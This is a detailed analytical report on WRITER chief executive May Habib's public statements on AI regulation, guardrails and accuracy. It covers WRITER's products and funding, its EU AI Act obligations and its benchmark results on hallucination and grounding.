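# May Habib of WRITER: public statements on AI regulation and safety

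## Who May Habib is and what WRITER sells

May Habib is the co-founder and chief executive of WRITER, a San Francisco company that builds language models and AI agents for large businesses. In articles, interviews and conference talks, she has taken positions on who should set the rules for AI, how accurate and controllable it must be before a large company can rely on it, what "superintelligence" means and what AI will do to jobs. She speaks as a vendor whose customers include insurers, asset managers and drug companies, and much of what she has said reflects what such customers demand of a supplier.

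### From finance to language software

Habib studied economics and Near Eastern languages at Harvard and then went into finance. She was an analyst at Lehman Brothers from June 2007 to February 2009, then vice president at Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, until January 2013, according to *Writer*, a company profile by Yuan and Sundar (2025) for the venture investor Contrary. At Lehman she helped US software companies raise capital, according to her author biography for the World Economic Forum's *How companies*. At Mubadala her work on semiconductor investments included research on the chipmaker NVIDIA.

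Her business partner since then has been Waseem Alshikh, a computer scientist who was working on statistical machine translation, software that learns to translate from large collections of existing translations. Habib wrote to him on Twitter and they met in Dubai. Observer's *How Writer CEO May Habib Transforms Language Tech Into Enterprise A.I* (2026) puts the meeting in 2011, but Yuan and Sundar put it in 2013, the year the pair founded the translation company Qordoba. Qordoba translated textbooks, legal documents, apps and websites, and from 2014 it prepared content for clients such as LinkedIn, HSBC and SAP to use in new markets. It raised $23 million and reached 50 customers.

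The founders changed their plans because of the transformer, the neural-network design introduced in June 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. According to Yuan and Sundar, Habib and Alshikh thought it could not only translate French into English but also rewrite text to follow a company's house style. In 2020 Qordoba became WRITER, with Habib as chief executive and Alshikh as chief technology officer. The early product was close to a rule-checker for prose. In *From Finance to Tech*, Habib told Connley that one customer, Ellevest, had a rule in its style guide to change "working women" to "women in the workforce".

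Large companies were wary of anything beyond that. Habib removed a slide about "AI writing" from the sales presentation because she feared it would scare buyers away. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended most of that reluctance, and Yuan and Sundar report that WRITER's annual recurring revenue grew from $2 million in 2022 to over $47 million in 2024.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. To answer a question, the program predicts a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure doesn't check the result against the facts, so a model can produce a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, usually called a hallucination. An insurer that uses a model to summarise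 medical files needs a way to catch hallucinations.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a search function and a customer database. It writes an instruction for one of the tools, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or a person intervenes.

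In *Writer's May Habib*, a March 2025 interview with Runtime, she described such a system at a large hotel chain. It connects to search data, updates 20,000 websites without human intervention and alerts a user only when a change might break something. Hallucinations are riskier in an agent than in a chat window, where somebody may notice the wrong sentence, because an agent can act on the error and repeat it across thousands of pages.

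### The product

WRITER sells models, retrieval, guardrails and building tools as a single package, which Habib calls "full stack". The models are the Palmyra family. WRITER builds them itself because, Habib argues, a bank or health insurer will ask what went into the training data. Yuan and Sundar report that the models ranged from 128 million to 43 billion parameters in early 2024. Palmyra Creative, for marketing and other consumer-facing text, has 122 billion. Palmyra Med handles clinical summaries and medical coding, and Palmyra Fin handles financial analysis. By April 2025 Palmyra Fin had scored 73% on the Level III chartered financial analyst exam, against 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4. That is a real advantage over a general model, but GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result doesn't show how Palmyra compares with the general models of late 2026.

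Retrieval gives a model access to the customer's own documents, so it can base an answer on the company's actual policy or contract. In the common method, software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The cutting can separate a sentence from the context that explains it, and closeness in numbers is a crude test of relevance. WRITER's version, Knowledge Graph, uses a specialised language model to record how pieces of information relate to one another, then uses those links in retrieval. Yuan and Sundar report that it reached 86% accuracy on RobustQA, a question-answering test, ahead of seven methods of the common kind. Roughly one question in seven still lacked a correct answer,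 which is a high rate for a claims department and one reason customers want further checks.

Those checks are part of the guardrails, the rules and technical limits meant to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. Some guardrails apply to what the system writes, and for these WRITER could build on its first product, which already compared text with a customer's written rules. Others apply to data. According to Yuan and Sundar, WRITER never trains its models on customers' data and follows a "zero data retention" approach, under which it stores information only as long as the platform needs it. That promise is looser than the name suggests, and a careful buyer would ask how long the platform needs the information. For agents, the relevant guardrails limit what they can do. In the World Economic Forum's *How to rebuild the enterprise for the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Habib asks for audit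 trails, role-based permissions and a clear list of steps that need a person's approval.

WRITER's tools for building AI applications and agents have grown fastest. AI Studio, released in June 2024, lets programmers build AI applications with code and other employees build them without it. AI HQ followed in April 2025. It lets technical and business staff build and manage agents together, and includes more than 100 ready-made agents for work such as sales and customer support. By spring 2026 the company also offered Writer Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks. *Agent of Change* (McGirt, 2026), a profile in the business magazine Inc., describes a company that once sold only content generation and now sells agents for complex processes, "even in highly regulated industries". *Writer AI* (Everything-PR, 2026), a trade-press profile from August, says that customers can also have WRITER's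 products installed on their own premises, and names Microsoft Copilot as the main competitor.

### Funding and ownership

WRITER closed its largest funding round in November 2024, raising $200 million at a valuation of $1.9 billion, about 40 times its annual recurring revenue. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company, says that Premji Invest, Radical Ventures and ICONIQ Growth jointly led the round and that the other investors included the venture arms of Adobe, Citi, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. Part of the money was for ready-made applications in health care, retail and financial services.

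WRITER's *Newsroom* page lists total funding of $326 million. The known rounds add up to that amount: $5 million in 2020, $121 million over two rounds between November 2021 and September 2023, and the $200 million round. The total therefore leaves out the $23 million investors had put into Qordoba.

WRITER may have raised more money since its 2024 round, but the evidence is weak. Salesforce Ventures disclosed a new investment in WRITER in October 2025 without giving the amount, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. In April 2026 WRITER's own figure for total funding was still $326 million, and Observer still treated the 2024 round as the latest. Everything-PR put the total at $369 million in August 2026, with the valuation still at $1.9 billion. The extra $43 million may reflect an investment that WRITER has not announced, or it may be a mistake. WRITER appears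 to remain a private, venture-backed company, with no publicly known sale or merger and a valuation that is now two years old.

### Why regulated customers matter

A supplier selling software to a bank, an insurer or a hospital group has to persuade security and compliance staff as well as the department that wants to use it. Security staff ask where the data will go, and compliance staff ask whether the use would break the law or a regulator's rules. Either group can stop the purchase. Their questions typically reach the supplier in a request for proposals (RFP), a document in which the buyer lists its requirements and asks how suppliers meet them.

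Habib (2024), in *I've read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies*, reproduced some of these questions and sorted them into a matrix of obligations. The questions included whether the supplier anonymises and encrypts sensitive data, how it detects bias and whether it repeats the tests over time, whether it rehearses its response to an outage, and who monitors the system and in what roles. She wrote that these customers' requests had shaped WRITER's trust and safety programme.

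Governance is therefore part of what WRITER sells. Sheridan's *This Founder Bet Against the ChatGPT Hype* (2026) reports that Habib expected large organisations to adopt AI because of governance, security and integration, and that novelty would matter little. She pitches to companies directly and presents compliance points alongside the proposed uses. Sheridan counts roughly 300 enterprise customers, including AstraZeneca, Cigna, Prudential and Vanguard. Two customers, the consultancy Accenture and the asset manager Vanguard, also invested in WRITER's $100 million funding round of September 2023. In a statement for that round, quoted in MergerLinks' *ICONIQ Growth led the $100m Series B round in Writer* (2023), Habib called WRITER's models "auditable, inspectable, and hostable", meaning that a customer can examine how they work and run them on computers it controls.

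Regulated customers also bring some of the hardest work. Habib told Runtime that in areas such as insurance claims and medical summaries, software already handles the routine cases. The remaining 5% to 15% need a person and take up 80% to 90% of the effort. Employees know how to handle these cases, but nobody has written it down. This makes guardrails harder to build, because someone has to get the rules from employees before a system can check against them.

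When Habib calls for auditable AI, she is also describing her company's product. That does not make her wrong, and customers with legal duties of their own have good reason to check that the product is auditable before they sign. But support for a rule that would bind WRITER, or an admission about the limits of its own systems, is better evidence of what she believes than praise for guardrails, which requires nothing of the company.

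### The public record

Habib's signed articles carry the most weight because she had time to choose the words and can fairly be held to them. Fortune's *May Habib* author page lists two op-eds, from May 2024 and February 2026. The World Economic Forum's author page lists five pieces, one of them a short contribution to a joint article. A post she signed on WRITER's blog in January 2026 also counts as her own statement, although the blog exists to promote the company.

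Habib's three recent articles overlap so heavily that they are best treated as statements of one position. The Forum article of December 2025 and the Fortune op-ed of February 2026 both include a line about how some step in a process "survive[d] for 20 years", and the blog post and the op-ed both describe a "content strategist" becoming a "growth architect".

In press and podcast interviews, somebody else picks the subjects Habib talks about. Her answers are brief, and editors shorten them further. Runtime and Connley both state that they condensed their interviews. Editors may have cut qualifications she made, and if she doesn't mention a topic, it may be only because nobody asked. Connley's interview is undated, but it refers to ChatGPT and gives WRITER's funding as $26 million, so it took place between November 2022 and WRITER's September 2023 funding round.

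Conference talks are weaker evidence unless a recording or transcript exists. Web Summit, the organiser, published *AI isn't failing, organisations are*, a summary of Habib's February 2026 talk in Qatar. AI software wrote the summary from an AI-made transcript, and Web Summit warns readers to verify it. The summary is good enough to establish the topics of the talk but not to support quotations, least of all its most striking line, that artificial general intelligence is "effectively present".

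Unsigned company pages and legal documents are statements by WRITER rather than Habib. This includes the *Newsroom* page, which describes a vision of expanding "human capacity through superintelligence", though Habib presumably approves of it. Legal terms have an even narrower purpose, since lawyers write them to define the company's obligations.

Habib's main statements, in order of date:

- Late 2022 to September 2023, to Connley: without "proper regulation" of AI, gender equality will regress.
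- September 2023, in the funding announcement that MergerLinks carried: customers can audit, inspect and host WRITER's models.
- January 2024, in the World Economic Forum's *How companies* (2024): employees should speed up the use of AI, and AI should not replace them.
- May 2024, in the World Economic Forum's *How can GenAI be optimized for people and processes?* (2024): companies that adopt generative AI have to trade cost against scale.
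- 29 May 2024, Habib in Fortune: common guardrails are ultimately the government's responsibility, and vendors and customers must act in the meantime.
- January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *The trust imperative* (2025): companies cannot scale AI without trust, which depends on reliability and transparency among other things.
- January 2025, in her part of Christensen, Skarstein and colleagues' *5 ideas to build a better future* (2025): companies should redesign jobs instead of cutting them.
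- March 2025, to Runtime: superintelligence means a controllable company system that knows more than any one person.
- December 2025, for the World Economic Forum: companies must redesign themselves around agents and supervise what the agents do.
- 30 January 2026, on the company blog, Habib (2026), in *Leading through the agentic revolution*: leaders must rebuild how work is done, or AI will widen inequity.
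- February 2026, at Web Summit in Qatar: company structures are holding AI back.
- 24 February 2026, in Fortune, Habib (2026), in *The AI leadership reckoning is here*: disappointing results from AI are a failure of leadership.
- April 2026, at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, as Observer reported: why so many companies' AI strategies fail.

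## Who should set the rules for AI

In her earliest known remark on regulation, Habib told Connley in late 2022 or 2023, "Without proper regulation, we'll surely regress on gender equality." Her reason was that language models learn from text written by people and so pick up their biases. For example, a model trained on decades of job references might describe men as leaders and women as helpful, and a company that used it to write new references would spread that bias.

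That is a reason to worry about biased models, but it doesn't explain why the remedy should be regulation rather than better training data or a more careful employer. Habib did not name a law or a regulator. She went straight on to describe how WRITER's product helps companies use inclusive language, and added that employers need policies to support the change in wording. The remark suggests that she did not expect good intentions to be enough, but it gives almost no indication of what "proper" rules would contain.

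### The argument of the 2024 op-ed

Habib wrote in Fortune on 29 May 2024 that responsibility for a common set of guardrails "ultimately lies with the government". She praised President Biden's executive order on AI, the trustworthiness framework from the US standards agency NIST, the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Safety Institute. But she argued that together they made only a "rough patchwork" of guidelines, which differed from region to region and could not keep up with the technology. Until governments did better, she wrote, vendors and their business customers would have to make AI safe themselves.

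Habib does not explain why governments should have the final responsibility. The best reason is probably implied by the word "common", since only a government can bind every vendor, including those whose customers make no demands.

Her complaint about the patchwork of AI rules has better support. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's global tracker of AI rules, reports that countries disagree even on what counts as AI. Some have passed statutes, while others rely on voluntary principles or existing regulators. An international company may end up applying the strictest definition everywhere.

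Events since 2024 also support the complaint about speed. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and the EU has since delayed some of the heaviest. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law moved the start of the rules for many high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include screening job applicants. A bank shopping for a recruitment tool when Habib's op-ed appeared would have had to wait three and a half years for the Act's detailed requirements.

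Somebody had to act in the meantime, and vendors and buyers were the obvious candidates. But this approach also creates a patchwork, because each of the more than one hundred RFPs Habib had read contains one company's rules for its own suppliers. Her implicit answer is that the RFPs were converging, since she could sort their demands into a single scheme.

### The matrix

The scheme has four areas of obligation (data, models, systems and operations) and three responsible parties (vendors, enterprises and governments). Habib lists topics within each area and advises companies, for each topic, to write down the main obligations, say what is at stake, define what "good" looks like and decide how to measure it. She then works through one topic from each area.

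| Area | Topics | Worked example | What the enterprise asks itself | What its RFP asks the vendor | Government's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Integrity, provenance, privacy, storage, legal compliance | Privacy | Which data are sensitive, and how could they leak? | Do you anonymise, encrypt and control access to sensitive data? | Not given |
| Models | Transparency, accuracy, bias, toxicity, misuse | Bias | Where could bias arise, and how much error can we tolerate? | How do you detect, reduce and keep testing for bias? | Not given |
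| Systems | Security, reliability, customisation, configuration | Reliability | What does an outage cost us? | Do you rehearse and measure your response to outages? | Not given |
| Operations | Software development, testing, access policies, ethics | Ethics | What role do people play in our AI programmes? | Do you define who monitors the system and in what role? | Not given |

The bias row shows how a buyer's concern becomes a requirement for the vendor. Suppose a bank wants a model to help managers draft performance reviews. It first asks where bias could enter, which decisions the drafts will affect and what harm a mistake could do. It might decide that two employees with the same record should get equally warm reviews, regardless of sex. To test this, it could change only the names in a manager's notes and compare the drafts. The RFP then requires the vendor to "describe the mechanisms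 and methodologies you employ to detect and mitigate biases", and to explain how it repeats its tests over time.

The bank had asked itself how much error it could tolerate, but the RFP only requires vendors to describe a method. A vendor with a poor test result could therefore answer honestly and in full. The bank's threshold would protect it only if the bank wrote the number into the contract.

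WRITER told researchers at Stanford University that it trains a model further if its outputs skew by more than 15% across prompts that mention different identities. The figure appears in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, which scores the company on 100 indicators of openness and covers Palmyra X5, its flagship model from April 2025. The report doesn't explain how WRITER calculates the skew. WRITER did not publish the results of its risk tests, but it offers customers a technical report on those risks under a confidentiality agreement.

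Habib calls regulation ultimately the government's job, but she does not say what governments should do about bias or any other topic in her matrix. The matrix has 54 combinations of 18 topics and three parties, and the worked examples cover eight, all of them for enterprises or vendors. On bias, a government might set a legal limit on unequal results, require test results to be published, or give the employee a right of appeal. These measures would impose very different costs on WRITER, and the op-ed is compatible with any of them.

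### What contracts can and cannot do

Contracts have strengths as a stopgap. A buyer can add a demand to its next request for proposals, and a supplier that wants the sale has to meet it within weeks. The demand can be far more specific than a statute, and the buyer can withhold payment or leave if the supplier fails to deliver.

But a contract protects the people who sign it. The employee with an unfair review and the novelist whose book is in the training data have no say in the RFP, and usually no right to enforce what the vendor promised the bank. The AI Act tries to help such outsiders, who wouldn't see a confidential report to customers, by requiring model providers to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is supposed to help people exercise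 their rights, especially in copyright and data protection.

Habib could fairly reply that buyers have legal duties to outsiders. If a bank can be sued for discriminating against staff, its lawyers have good reason to ask the supplier about bias, and the contract passes the requirements of existing law on to the vendor. This works when the law already holds the buyer responsible and the victim can prove the harm, but less well when the victim never learns that a model was involved. The EU drafted an AI Liability Directive to address inconsistent rules on liability for harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 because, according to White & Case, there was no consensus on core issues.

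Contracts can also move responsibility away from the vendor. WRITER told Stanford CRFM that it offers Palmyra X5 "as is" and that downstream users are accountable for using the model responsibly, within its acceptable use policy. These terms give the customer most of the responsibility, while the op-ed assigns it to "us", meaning vendors and customers together.

### WRITER signs the EU code

The closest thing to a test of the op-ed came on 1 August 2025, when WRITER announced that it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a set of public commitments that no customer had drafted. The code is voluntary and helps providers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the AI Act. In the announcement, *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice*, general counsel Rowan Reynolds (2025) wrote that "balanced and practical rules" build trust and leave room to innovate, and called the EU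 a leader in the debate. The announcement does not quote Habib.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed WRITER as a signatory in September 2026, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The list had shrunk from 28 full signatories in April to 21, and WRITER was on both versions.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is by far the most demanding and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. In *WRITER's approach to global AI regulation*, a legal page published on the day of the announcement, Writer (2025) states that all its models fall below that threshold. It must therefore keep technical documentation, give customers the information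 they need to build on the models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the error. Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or 42% of the threshold.

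WRITER gave Stanford CRFM the real figures for Palmyra X5. The model has 456 billion parameters but uses only about 50 billion for any one token, and it trained on 4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. WRITER also reported using 512 NVIDIA H100 chips for about four weeks, which supports this estimate because those chips could have done at most about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, even at their theoretical top speed.

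WRITER also reported a total of 3 × 10^25 operations including experiments, which is above the threshold. This doesn't necessarily mean the model exceeds it, because the Act applies to the computation used for a particular model, and the total includes abandoned runs and trials on smaller models. The total may also be wrong. At the efficiency of the final run, that many operations would take about 8.5 million chip-hours. WRITER's reported computing bill of $6 million would cover those only at about 70 cents an hour, far below normal rental prices.

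### Palmyra X6 and the missing summary

The 2025 assessment does not establish which duties apply to WRITER's current flagship, Palmyra X6, released on 13 August 2026. WRITER said it had not derived X5 from any other model, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026), it made X6 by further training GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Without computation figures for both the original training and WRITER's further training, outsiders can't tell whether WRITER owes the full set of duties for X6, a reduced set or none.

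This matters most for the training-data summary. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed WRITER's X5 and X6 among 46 models that the lab believes need a public summary but for which it found none. The list also includes models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and it complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that providers' summaries are very hard to find, so WRITER may have published one that the lab missed.

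WRITER isn't late with a training data summary for X5. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to produce summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. X6 doesn't get that extension if WRITER counts as its provider, and WRITER would then have to account for the data it used to make its own changes. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a missing summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of WRITER's size, the maximum would be €15 million, since 3% of its 2024 recurring revenue would have been about $1.4 million.

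On its legal page, WRITER committed to providing summary information about training content. It had earlier been less open with Stanford, which scored it 72 out of 100. WRITER earned points for disclosing the amount of data, the mix of languages and the cost of training, though a company can earn some points just by admitting that it lacks a policy. It did not name its main public datasets, its licensed sources or its web crawler, which are the details a novelist or a newspaper would need.

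### Labelling what the machine writes

Under the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, a grace period that has just ended. Here too, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to a guide to enforcement by Massa, Grech and Scicluna.

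WRITER said on its legal page it "should be self-evident" to users that the platform's output comes from AI, and promised to follow further guidance. This is surely evident to an employee who has just typed a request, and the Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. But the marking rule also serves people who see the text later. WRITER's hotel customer uses an agent to update 20,000 websites, and a traveller reading one of them cannot tell who or what wrote it.

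WRITER released X5 without a watermark or other hidden tag in the model's output. It told Stanford CRFM that detection was not a priority because most customers used the model in controlled settings with logged access. This shows the weakness of a buyer's standard, since a hotel chain can use logs to check what its agent wrote, but they don't help the traveller. WRITER may have added marking since then. The 2025 legal page does not describe a method, and on 2 October 2026 the company's Trust Center described WRITER as continuing "to evaluate our obligations" under the Act, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *EU AI Act compliance commitment* (2026).

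### Credential or commitment

The signature could be seen as marketing that required little of WRITER. The law would have imposed the transparency and copyright duties anyway, and the hardest chapter doesn't apply to the company. Signing gave WRITER a recognised way to show compliance, which the European Commission says brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also put WRITER on an official list next to Google and Microsoft, which is useful to a much smaller company that sells to banks and insurers.

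WRITER had used another credential in the same way two months earlier. On 28 May 2025, it announced in *WRITER's AI Agent Platform Achieves ISO Certifications* (Writer, 2025) that it had met ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The assessor, A-LIGN, checked the company against security and privacy standards at the same time. ISO 42001 covers processes, such as who is responsible for a risk and how the company reviews it, so a certificate doesn't show that a model is accurate or fair. The announcement included praise from a customer and introduced the Trust Center, where customers' security and legal teams can find certificates, bias audits and test results. WRITER's legal page later listed the certification among its steps towards complying with the AI Act.

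There is also evidence for the more generous reading. WRITER told Stanford that in autumn 2024 it joined the AI Pact, an EU scheme for companies that promise to prepare early for the Act. That was a few months after Habib wrote that vendors should act before governments were ready, and nearly a year before the duties for WRITER's models began. The lighter chapters also place demands on companies that sign them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and chose to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

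The two readings are compatible, but the signature is weak evidence of conviction because WRITER gave up so little by signing. A detailed summary of X5's training data, published before the 2027 deadline, would be much better evidence. It would help people who will never be WRITER's customers and give competitors and copyright lawyers information they could use.

### Silence on the American debate

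WRITER has been much less specific about regulation in its home country. It said on its legal page that it was tracking state laws, executive orders and a possible federal bill, and that it looked forward to "more clarity". It did not say what the rules should be or who should write them.

The main dispute has been over pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state laws with a national standard. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters argue that a tangle of state rules will hold back innovation. Opponents want states to be free to act while there is no comprehensive federal law. In July 2025 the Senate rejected an attempt to restrict state regulation. After another attempt failed in December, President Trump issued an executive order in favour of pre-emption, which Corporate Compliance Insights describes as more direct than his earlier AI action plan. *As AI CEOs clash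 over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of the big AI companies were arguing in public about who should regulate the most advanced systems.

Searches of the news and the web found no statement by Habib or WRITER on pre-emption, particular state laws, the frontier AI bills of 2026 or the calls to slow AI development. When Habib complained about regional inconsistency in her op-ed, she was comparing American, European and British initiatives, and she wrote of "the government" without saying which level she meant. The op-ed therefore doesn't show whether she supports a single federal law. Her words are consistent with both a national standard that replaced state laws and a national minimum that let states go further.

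## Accuracy, control and superintelligence

Habib argues that even a very good language model isn't accurate enough on its own for a large company. She explained this most fully on two podcasts. In early 2024, in *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, from the venture firm Madrona, she said that most suppliers sold either access to "raw large language models" or assistants for individual employees. A company that wanted a shared application had to connect a model to its own documents, add guardrails against hallucinations and compliance breaches, and collect feedback from users.

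By 2025 she was calling this combination of models, retrieval, guardrails and a building studio the "dominant design" for reliable AI, in Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*. She also wanted companies to keep checking their agents after launch. She compared this to managing staff, although she said she doesn't like to anthropomorphise AI. In her view, an agent needs a job description, someone to escalate problems to and regular performance reviews, and the company should retire it if it costs more than it's worth.

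The core of this argument is sound, because a model cannot apply a hospital's current drug policy unless somebody supplies it, and a test at launch does little to predict errors that appear six months later. But Habib also called the design "the only way" to build reliable systems, and its four parts are all products that WRITER sells, though a customer could buy the same parts from four different suppliers.

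### How a knowledge graph could cut false answers

Habib told Madrona that the common, chunk-based method of retrieval works well enough for an application with 50 documents. She said it fails in cases such as an assistant for nurses, which has to combine relevant facts scattered across a patient's ten-year history, hospital policy, government rules and drug makers' information.

Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient can take aspirin. In outline, a knowledge graph would handle the question like this:

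1. Beforehand, a specialised language model reads the documents and records links between the things they mention. It might record that the patient takes warfarin, that warfarin and aspirin together can cause bleeding, and that hospital policy requires a doctor's approval for the combination.
2. When the question arrives, the software finds the patient and aspirin in the graph.
3. It follows the links from both and collects the passages behind them.
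4. A general model receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
5. Guardrails check the draft answer, and uncertain cases go to a person.

The patient's record may never mention aspirin, and the bleeding warning doesn't mention the patient. A search for text similar to the question could therefore miss the connection, which the graph stores.

Each step can still fail. The model that builds the graph can miss a link or add a false one, and then everyone who asks a related question gets the same error. The policy may be out of date. The software may find another patient with the same name. Even when given the right passages, the general model may answer from its training data instead. If retrieval finds nothing, the model should report that, which many models do badly.

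### WRITER's test of its own model

WRITER's researchers measured that last problem in *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025). They built a test called FailSafeQA from 220 questions about the annual reports of US companies. They gave each model a question with a long extract from the report, then repeated the test with six changes to the question or the extract. Four left the question answerable: spelling mistakes, missing words, lay phrasing instead of financial terms, and text garbled as if by a bad scanner. The other two removed the extract or replaced it with an irrelevant one, in which case a safe model should decline to answer and explain why.

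Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark. Robustness (R) is the share of questions that a model passed in all five answerable versions, including the undamaged one. Grounding (G) is its average pass rate when the report was missing or irrelevant. The compliance score combines them:

compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

Kamble and colleagues set β at 0.5, which gives grounding more weight than robustness.

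| Model | Undamaged question | Robustness | Report missing | Report irrelevant | Grounding | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

WRITER's finance model, Palmyra-Fin, had the highest compliance score of the 24 models. Its large lead over GPT-4o supports Habib's view that general ability doesn't guarantee restraint. But it beat Qwen2.5-32B, a general open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by only 0.01, a difference that chance alone could produce on 220 questions. Qwen would have scored marginally higher if the score had given robustness and grounding equal weight.

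Palmyra-Fin also failed about a third of the time when the report was missing. Its grounding score was lower for writing tasks (0.65) than for answering questions (0.83). A marketing department that asks for a blog post about a report but forgets to attach it is therefore at particular risk. Kamble and colleagues suggest that users might get better results by asking a question to extract the facts before writing the post.

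FailSafeQA doesn't test WRITER's knowledge graph, because the report goes straight into the model's input. Each answer also comes from a short passage, so the test leaves out questions that combine several sources, such as the nurse's question.

There are few outside tests of Palmyra, and most don't measure whether the model sticks to a customer's documents. In October 2024 Writer announced that Palmyra X 004 had entered the top ten on two of Stanford's HELM leaderboards, scoring 86.1% on a broad set of tasks and 81.3% on an exam covering 57 subjects. Those are good results, but they measure general ability.

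The published scores for Palmyra X6, WRITER's current flagship, come from the company itself. SiliconANGLE reports an average of 0.87 on nine evaluations, against 0.86 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) is more careful about such scores than the marketing, and warns that they depend on the testing software. It says the engineers use public benchmarks "merely as a sanity check" and rely more on internal tests that imitate customers' work. A bank would be wise to test X6 on its own documents too.

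### The case for building its own models

Habib says WRITER builds its own models partly for control. She told Madrona that a supplier can hardly control the user's experience without controlling the model, since uptime, cost and accuracy all depend on it. WRITER's models could also run inside a customer's private cloud, close to data the customer didn't want to move. In March 2025 she told This Week in Fintech that a supplier that outsources its core technology can't be sure the answers are correct, or even what its product will do in six months.

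The other reason is disclosure. "Open source is not really open source, it's open weight," she told Runtime that month. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but the developer may keep the training data secret. She asked how WRITER could tell Goldman Sachs or UnitedHealthcare about training data it had never seen.

The control argument is strong against models that a supplier rents from another company, because the owner can change or withdraw them. It is much weaker against open-weight models, which a supplier can download, keep unchanged and run anywhere, so Habib's case against them depends on disclosure.

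WRITER's record on access to training data is mixed. Habib told This Week in Fintech that WRITER could give customers "access to the training data", which they don't get with Meta's open-weight Llama models. But WRITER told Stanford CRFM that no third party had access to the data behind Palmyra X5, citing confidentiality, security and trade secrecy. Taken at face value, her statement doesn't fit that answer, though customers may get descriptions or samples, or may have had access to an older model's data.

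She also told Masters of Scale that WRITER trained its models on "completely synthetic data", meaning text generated by other models. Matan-Paul Shetrit, WRITER's director of product management, told SiliconANGLE (2025) the same about X5. But WRITER described the data to Stanford as a mix of public internet data, licensed data and synthetic data, including financial reports, healthcare records and legal filings written by people. Habib may have meant only a later stage of training. The difference matters to compliance departments because web pages and health records raise copyright and privacy questions that purely synthetic data might largely avoid.

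### Whose weights?

In early 2024 Habib told Madrona that WRITER's models were "not fine-tuned open source" and that the company had built them from scratch. WRITER's staff later gave similar answers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When ZixuanKe, in *What is the base model of Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K?*, suggested that the finance model was really Llama, the staff replied that it came from an earlier Palmyra model and shared only Llama's architecture. An architecture is the design of the network, so a company can copy it and still do all the training itself.

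In *Base model?*, KevalRx, who identified as a physician, complained of "very substantial knowledge gaps" in the medical model and asked why WRITER hadn't started from a good open-weight model. Staff said much the same about this model, replying that WRITER's own models scored better than Llama.

WRITER has since started from other companies' weights at least twice. In September 2025 it released a family of small models, described in its *Introducing the Palmyra-mini family* (2025). The model card for one of them, *Palmyra Mini*, lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B as the starting point, and another began with weights from NVIDIA. WRITER called the family "completely open models", although by Habib's own distinction they are open-weight.

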